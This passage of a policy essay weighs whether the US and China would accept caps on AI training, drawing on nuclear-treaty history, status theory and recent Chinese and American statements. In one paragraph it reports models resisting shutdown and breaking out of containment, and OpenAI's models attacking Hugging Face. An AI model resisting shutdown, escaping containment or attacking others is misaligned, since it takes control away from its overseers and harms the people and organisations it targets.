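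The dates don't fit that explanation well. China's 1964 test qualified it for the same rank from the first day, yet it refused for almost 24 years. Because the offer stayed the same all that time, it can't by itself explain why Beijing changed its mind in 1991.

Much else had changed. China had taken its UN seat in 1971 and joined the IAEA in 1984, so it was no longer an outsider in these institutions. Its economic reforms depended on foreign technology. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, China was isolated, and members of the US Congress who wanted to restrict its trade also complained about its nuclear and missile exports. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would leave China as the only one of the five outside it. Two months later Toshiki Kaifu, the Japanese prime minister, became the first leader of a major industrial democracy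 to visit China since the killings, and Premier Li Peng told him that China would join too.

Fear of standing alone is a concern about status, so status probably did play a part in China's decision to join. But joining also required little of China. It kept its weapons, took on no general duty to let inspectors see its military sites, and carried out its largest underground nuclear test ten weeks after it joined. It mainly gave up some freedom to export nuclear technology.

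Recognition also brought more than prestige, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without it to renounce nuclear weapons. We therefore can't use this case to separate the political benefit of the title from the material benefit of keeping the bomb. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by naming the United States and China as the two countries allowed to train the largest models under supervision. Both might accept gladly, but every other country would have the same complaint China had in 1968. India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, has never signed it and exploded its first nuclear device in 1974.

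The test ban is a harder and therefore more useful case, because it froze China's knowledge at a much lower level than that of the United States. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston, who later ran the Chinese survey experiment with Quek, argues that China signed partly to protect its image, since it did not want to be the state that wrecked a popular treaty. This supports the idea that standing can outweigh some material loss. However, China had finished a last series of tests two months before it signed, and neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

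### Research on status

The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko offer a general explanation in *Status Seekers* (2010), based on social identity theory, a psychological account of how people draw self-respect from the groups they belong to. They argue that a state unhappy with its rank can imitate the leading powers to join them, compete to overtake them, or seek distinction in some other field. Its choice depends partly on whether the leading powers will let it in. They read China's more cooperative diplomacy from the 1990s as a search for distinction as a responsible great power, and advise Washington to reward such behaviour with recognition.

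WAICO fits the last of these strategies quite well, since China can lead in bringing AI to poorer countries even while it trails in models and compute. But the fit may be too easy, because the theory could also have explained other choices. Asking to join an American-led body would have counted as imitation, and racing ahead with bigger models as competition. The theory needs to predict which strategy a state will choose before the state chooses it.

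In *Lost in Translation* (2017), Steven Ward criticizes the borrowing of this idea from psychology. He points out that mobility originally meant an individual leaving a low-status group for a better one, which China cannot do. Findings about people who change groups are therefore weak evidence about whether a rising state will become more cooperative when the leading powers admit it to their club. Ward's criticism removes much of the psychological support for expecting a council seat to change leaders' policy, though it doesn't show that they are indifferent to rank.

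A seat is also worth less to Beijing than it was when China had few institutions of its own. China can now show its public an organization with headquarters in Shanghai and 38 founding members. A junior post in an American-designed agency would add little to that and might look like a step down. Washington would probably have to offer at least an equal share in drafting the rules and a chair that alternates between the two countries.

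## When interests and not appearances prevent agreement

A council seat or a tactful announcement helps only if embarrassment is what stops a government from accepting the limit. A government that mainly wants the capability the limit would take away will refuse however its rival presents the demand. Chris McGuire, whose essay appeared just before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, thinks China is such a government.

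### The case for "maximum pressure"

McGuire grants that the two countries share an interest. If terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, both could suffer, and over the long term they will have to cooperate. But he thinks Beijing worries less about terrorists than about falling further behind the United States. Beijing is eight months behind, believes it can catch up, and will refuse any limit that would stop it.

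He also thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He traces China's distrust of arms control partly to its history. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments in 1962, and the next year they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. China's leaders have not had a similar scare. He adds that nobody could verify a limit on Chinese AI, and that China would probably break it.

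McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope for the best. It could wait for an AI disaster bad enough to change Beijing's mind. Or it could close every loophole in the controls and widen its lead until Beijing saw American AI as a profound threat. China would then want to negotiate even modest constraints on the United States, and would comply with the agreement for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

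In the acceptance condition, M is now too large for China to agree, because a limit would require it to give up its hope of catching up. If the American lead widened, B would rise because China would gain more protection from a limit on American models, and M would fall because China would have less hope of catching up anyway.

### From eight months to twenty-four

The eight-month figure is well supported, since CAISI reached the same estimate and Epoch AI's average is seven. McGuire gives no calculation for the larger gap of 18 to 24 months, but a rough one is possible. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. Together these make a twelvefold improvement each year, so a country with *k* times less compute trails by

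lag in years = ln *k* / ln 12

If *k* is 7, roughly the present American advantage, the lag is about nine months, close to the measured gap. McGuire says China will produce only about 2% as much computing power as American firms this year. If the controls left China with only its own production, *k* would approach 50 and the lag would approach 19 months. A lag of 24 months would require a *k* of 144.

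Eighteen months is plausible if the controls actually stop smuggling, foreign rentals and the servicing of chipmaking machines, but 24 months looks much harder. The formula also leaves out distillation, which helps a follower copy a leader, and the foreign chips China already has, which will keep working for years.

The bigger problem is that the gap would widen too slowly. A gap measured in months cannot grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower stops completely. If Chinese developers advanced at half the American pace, they would take 20 months to fall 18 months behind and 32 months to fall 24 behind. If Amodei's warning of an internet takeover within six to twelve months is even roughly right, the danger would arrive before the gap was wide enough to provide leverage.

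It's also unclear whether a twenty-four-month gap would change Beijing's mind. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap ran as high as fourteen months between 2023 and 2025, and Beijing did not ask for a joint cap on training. McGuire could reply that Beijing still expected to catch up, but a government counting on its own chip industry might still expect to catch up from twenty-four months behind.

A wider lead would also give Washington more to lose from any limit. McGuire admits that China would have little leverage in the negotiations. It's therefore hard to see why an American government two years ahead would offer even the modest constraints that are supposed to attract Beijing. Amodei argues that a lead gives America room to slow down, but this helps only if its president wants to slow down.

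### Beijing's other motives

The Geneva evidence is more than two years old. In late August 2026, China Central Television published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the conditions were that Washington separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" and prove that any rules bound American companies equally. Neither is a demand for chips, though a Chinese negotiator could easily use the first to argue against export controls. Beijing has also kept hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would be odd if it came to safety talks to get chips.

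The Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants the two governments to discuss a slowdown, argues that the United States has already met most of the condition about its own companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and starting in January 2028 an Illinois law will require outside audits of the most advanced models. The federal government has restricted the release of some American models under a secret licensing system that exempts Chinese open models. Beijing may not accept a secret system as proof. But if Washington published the rules and Beijing then raised a new objection, fairness would seem less likely to be Beijing's real concern.

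McGuire is partly right about arms control. China signed the nuclear test ban and has announced no test since 1996, but American officials have accused it of small secret ones. His claim about verification is fair for small hidden data centres but too strong for large declared ones, which inspectors could start counting soon. He also relies on American AI to catch cheats once the American lead is wide enough, but doesn't explain how a better model would find a hidden data centre.

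### What pressure might do instead

Pressure has already pushed China to build its own chip industry. Rhodium Group writes that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that by autumn 2025 China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School thinks American policy has slowed China's leading AI developers but may damage American interests in the long run. Both effects are likely, since China cannot yet buy or build the best lithography machines. If so, Washington's leverage would be greatest over the next few years and then shrink.

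China may also relax its own rules when it feels behind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle in which Beijing shifts the balance between control and growth according to how strong it believes its technology and economy are. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, for example, Chinese regulators published strict draft rules for similar systems and then softened them within months. If China fell further behind, Beijing might therefore become less cautious at home, even if it also became more eager to restrain the Americans.

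Maximum pressure would also have to last for years, but American chip policy has reversed several times since 2025. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls the administration's approach "erratic" and "deal-driven". If Beijing expects the next trade deal to loosen the controls, it can wait. Each new restriction would also support the charge of containment, so P could rise while McGuire waits for M to fall.

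### Loss of control in Chinese statements

If Beijing feared losing control of AI, it would have a reason to accept limits without more pressure. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists, and others have appeared since. These statements differ greatly in authority.

| Speaker | Standing | On the danger | On slowing down |
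|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | President and Party leader | Wants measures to "forestall loss of control" | Proposes monitoring and emergency systems instead |
| TC260, September 2026 | Official standards body | AI that improves itself may outrun human control | Calls for "attention and vigilance" |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Minister of State Security | Lists six kinds of risk, beginning with political security | Wants stronger Party leadership, not slower development |
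| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | AI could come to threaten human survival | Does not call for it |
| Gao Wen, December 2026 | Scientist on a national advisory committee | Rules should make AI trustworthy | "Development is paramount" |
| Yi Zeng, since 2023 | Scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe | Signed a call to pause the largest experiments |

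MIRI wants a halt to superintelligence development and chose the statements in its collection to show that China might agree to one. The collection is good evidence that Chinese officials discuss the danger openly, but weak evidence of what they would give up, because the officials call for governance and the calls to stop come from scientists.

Official warnings have grown stronger since McGuire wrote. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a very mild version of the shock he thought China's leaders had not yet had. Two months later, TC260's new risk framework covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment. The *Qiushi* article followed in November. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative, but adds that some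 may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Chen Yixin's essay helps explain why alarm about AI has not led to restraint. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, while Chinese officials mostly weigh political control against speed. Chen worries that fake videos of senior leaders could set off unrest, while the industrial ministries must raise adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices above 70% by 2027. A small community studies the dangers of the most advanced models, but Lee finds that it has far less authority than the officials pursuing control or speed. She also sees little support for restraint in the army's published doctrine.

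Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find more openness, describing the prevailing mood in China's technology and policy circles as scepticism rather than rejection. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy specialists privately expressed interest in slowing down as one response to growing risks. Readers cannot verify these private remarks, and an adviser who is interested in private may not argue for a slowdown inside the government.

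They also report that in June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government said nothing. It responded only after Amodei combined the idea with tighter chip controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks focused overwhelmingly on how he talked about China. This suggests that concern about appearing to give in mattered in September. But ignoring a letter from foreign employees is much easier than accepting a cap.

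Gao Wen's objection, by contrast, had little to do with who was asking, so a more respectful American proposal would not answer it. At a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, he opposed restrictions that hinder AI development "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

How much China would lose from a cap depends partly on what it wants AI for. Loke argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China's strategy favours long-term development over pursuing superintelligence. If so, a cap on the largest training runs would leave much of its plan intact, because factories and hospitals can use smaller models. Chinese companies are more ambitious. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says that Chinese developers take AI that matches people and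 improves itself more seriously than most observers believe, and that they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety work.

The Center for American Progress suspects that the Party fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from its own developers, whom it believes it controls. If so, Beijing would see a large benefit in limiting American training runs and only a small one in limiting its own. It might accept a cap on itself in exchange for the American one, but safety at home would not be a strong enough reason.

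### Why Trump resisted limits

The United States also has material reasons to refuse. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said that limits would please only China and that America was well ahead: "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Boak (2026) notes in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* that AI construction has accounted for much of the economic growth in Trump's second term, and that shares slipped that morning on the prospect of a slowdown. Vance thought the AI companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

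Trump repeated the message at the United Nations on 22 September, promising to encourage AI and not rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Two days later, before meeting Xi, he said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). According to Lee, Trump claimed that China wanted the same.

These are mostly arguments about M, although a president who feared looking weak would be unlikely to say so. They also need different answers. Bessent said on 8 September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A Chinese limit that inspectors could check would answer that objection, but not the Golden Goose argument, because slower AI investment would reduce American growth even if China also slowed down.

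Bessent's fear of losing may also be exaggerated. He has argued that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and dominate the country permanently. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe. If they are right, the United States would risk less by accepting a limit than Bessent assumes.

The administration has been more flexible in practice than Trump's posts suggest. It used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. On 29 September it secured a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described talks with Beijing on the same guardrails that Trump was rejecting in public.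 On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He evidently objected in part to how regulation would look, but none of these steps capped the size of a training run.

### Terms a president could defend

An American president could most easily defend a cap on single training runs, because companies could keep building data centres and selling the models they have. He would probably need China's limit to start the same day, with inspectors in Chinese data centres and a right to resume training if they found a breach. He could say the cap was meant to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists, a goal that was reportedly on Bessent's agenda for the September talks. ChinaTechNews reported that Bessent has also told an American audience he wants relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity".

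Public opinion might help such a president more than it would help Xi. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford figures cited by Asterisk. Before the November midterm elections, many American voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs. An American limit could therefore be popular at home, while Xi would be restricting something his public likes. However, American voters who dislike data centres may dislike a deal with Beijing even more.

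China may refuse these terms for material reasons, since they would also preserve much of the American lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle Chinese AI and use the threat to reach a mutual deal. Unlike McGuire, they want it to bargain soon, before the lead grows to two years. The threat could still make a deal harder for China's leaders to accept, because Chinese survey respondents punished a leader who backed down under American threats.

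### Telling the two costs apart

A refusal alone does not show which cost caused it. In a made-up example, states X and Y both reject a limit that would bring each a safety benefit of 8, with no reward for accepting and no penalty for refusing. X would lose 6 in capability and 5 politically, while Y would lose 10 in capability and 1 politically, so for each the costs exceed the benefit by 3. Two changes to the demand would distinguish the two cases.

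| Demand | State X: B − M − P | State Y: B − M − P |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 − 6 − 5 = −3, refuses | 8 − 10 − 1 = −3, refuses |
| Same limit, announced as the state's own policy | 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, accepts | 8 − 10 − 0 = −2, refuses |
| Smaller limit, original wording | 5 − 2 − 5 = −2, refuses | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, accepts |

If a state rejects a limit but then accepts the same limit under another name, that is the clearest sign that appearances (P) were the obstacle, because the state gives up exactly as much as before. Offering a larger reward doesn't help identify the obstacle, since 3 extra units would persuade both a state held back by appearances and one held back by its interests.

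Rejection of a fully reciprocal offer also suggests M, but less clearly. Reciprocity raises B as well as lowering P, because the rival's restraint makes the state safer. The state may also refuse because it expects the rival to cheat, so the offer has to include inspection before anyone can attribute a refusal to M. Governments can also misstate their reasons. One that wants to keep its capability may complain of humiliation because that sounds better and might win it softer terms.

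So far both governments have behaved more like Y. They accepted human control over nuclear weapons and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which required them to give up much, and neither government has accepted a cap on training. Terminology has hardly been an obstacle. Beijing's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's new term for AI, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), even though the Chinese text of the September agreement did not use it. In an interview published on 30 September, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, proposed that the two countries "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026)). But neither government has publicly offered the other an equal cap with inspection, so nobody knows whether either would refuse one.

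Specialists could use unofficial talks to find out whether interests or appearances are the obstacle. Americans could ask their Chinese counterparts whether China could accept either of two caps with identical wording and inspections, one above the largest training run China could finish next year and one well below that size. If the Chinese side could accept only the higher cap, the obstacle would probably be China's interest in larger training runs. If it refused both, the cause would more likely be the appearance of giving in, or doubt that Washington would keep its word. Chinese specialists could put the same question to the Americans, with both caps set relative to American plans.
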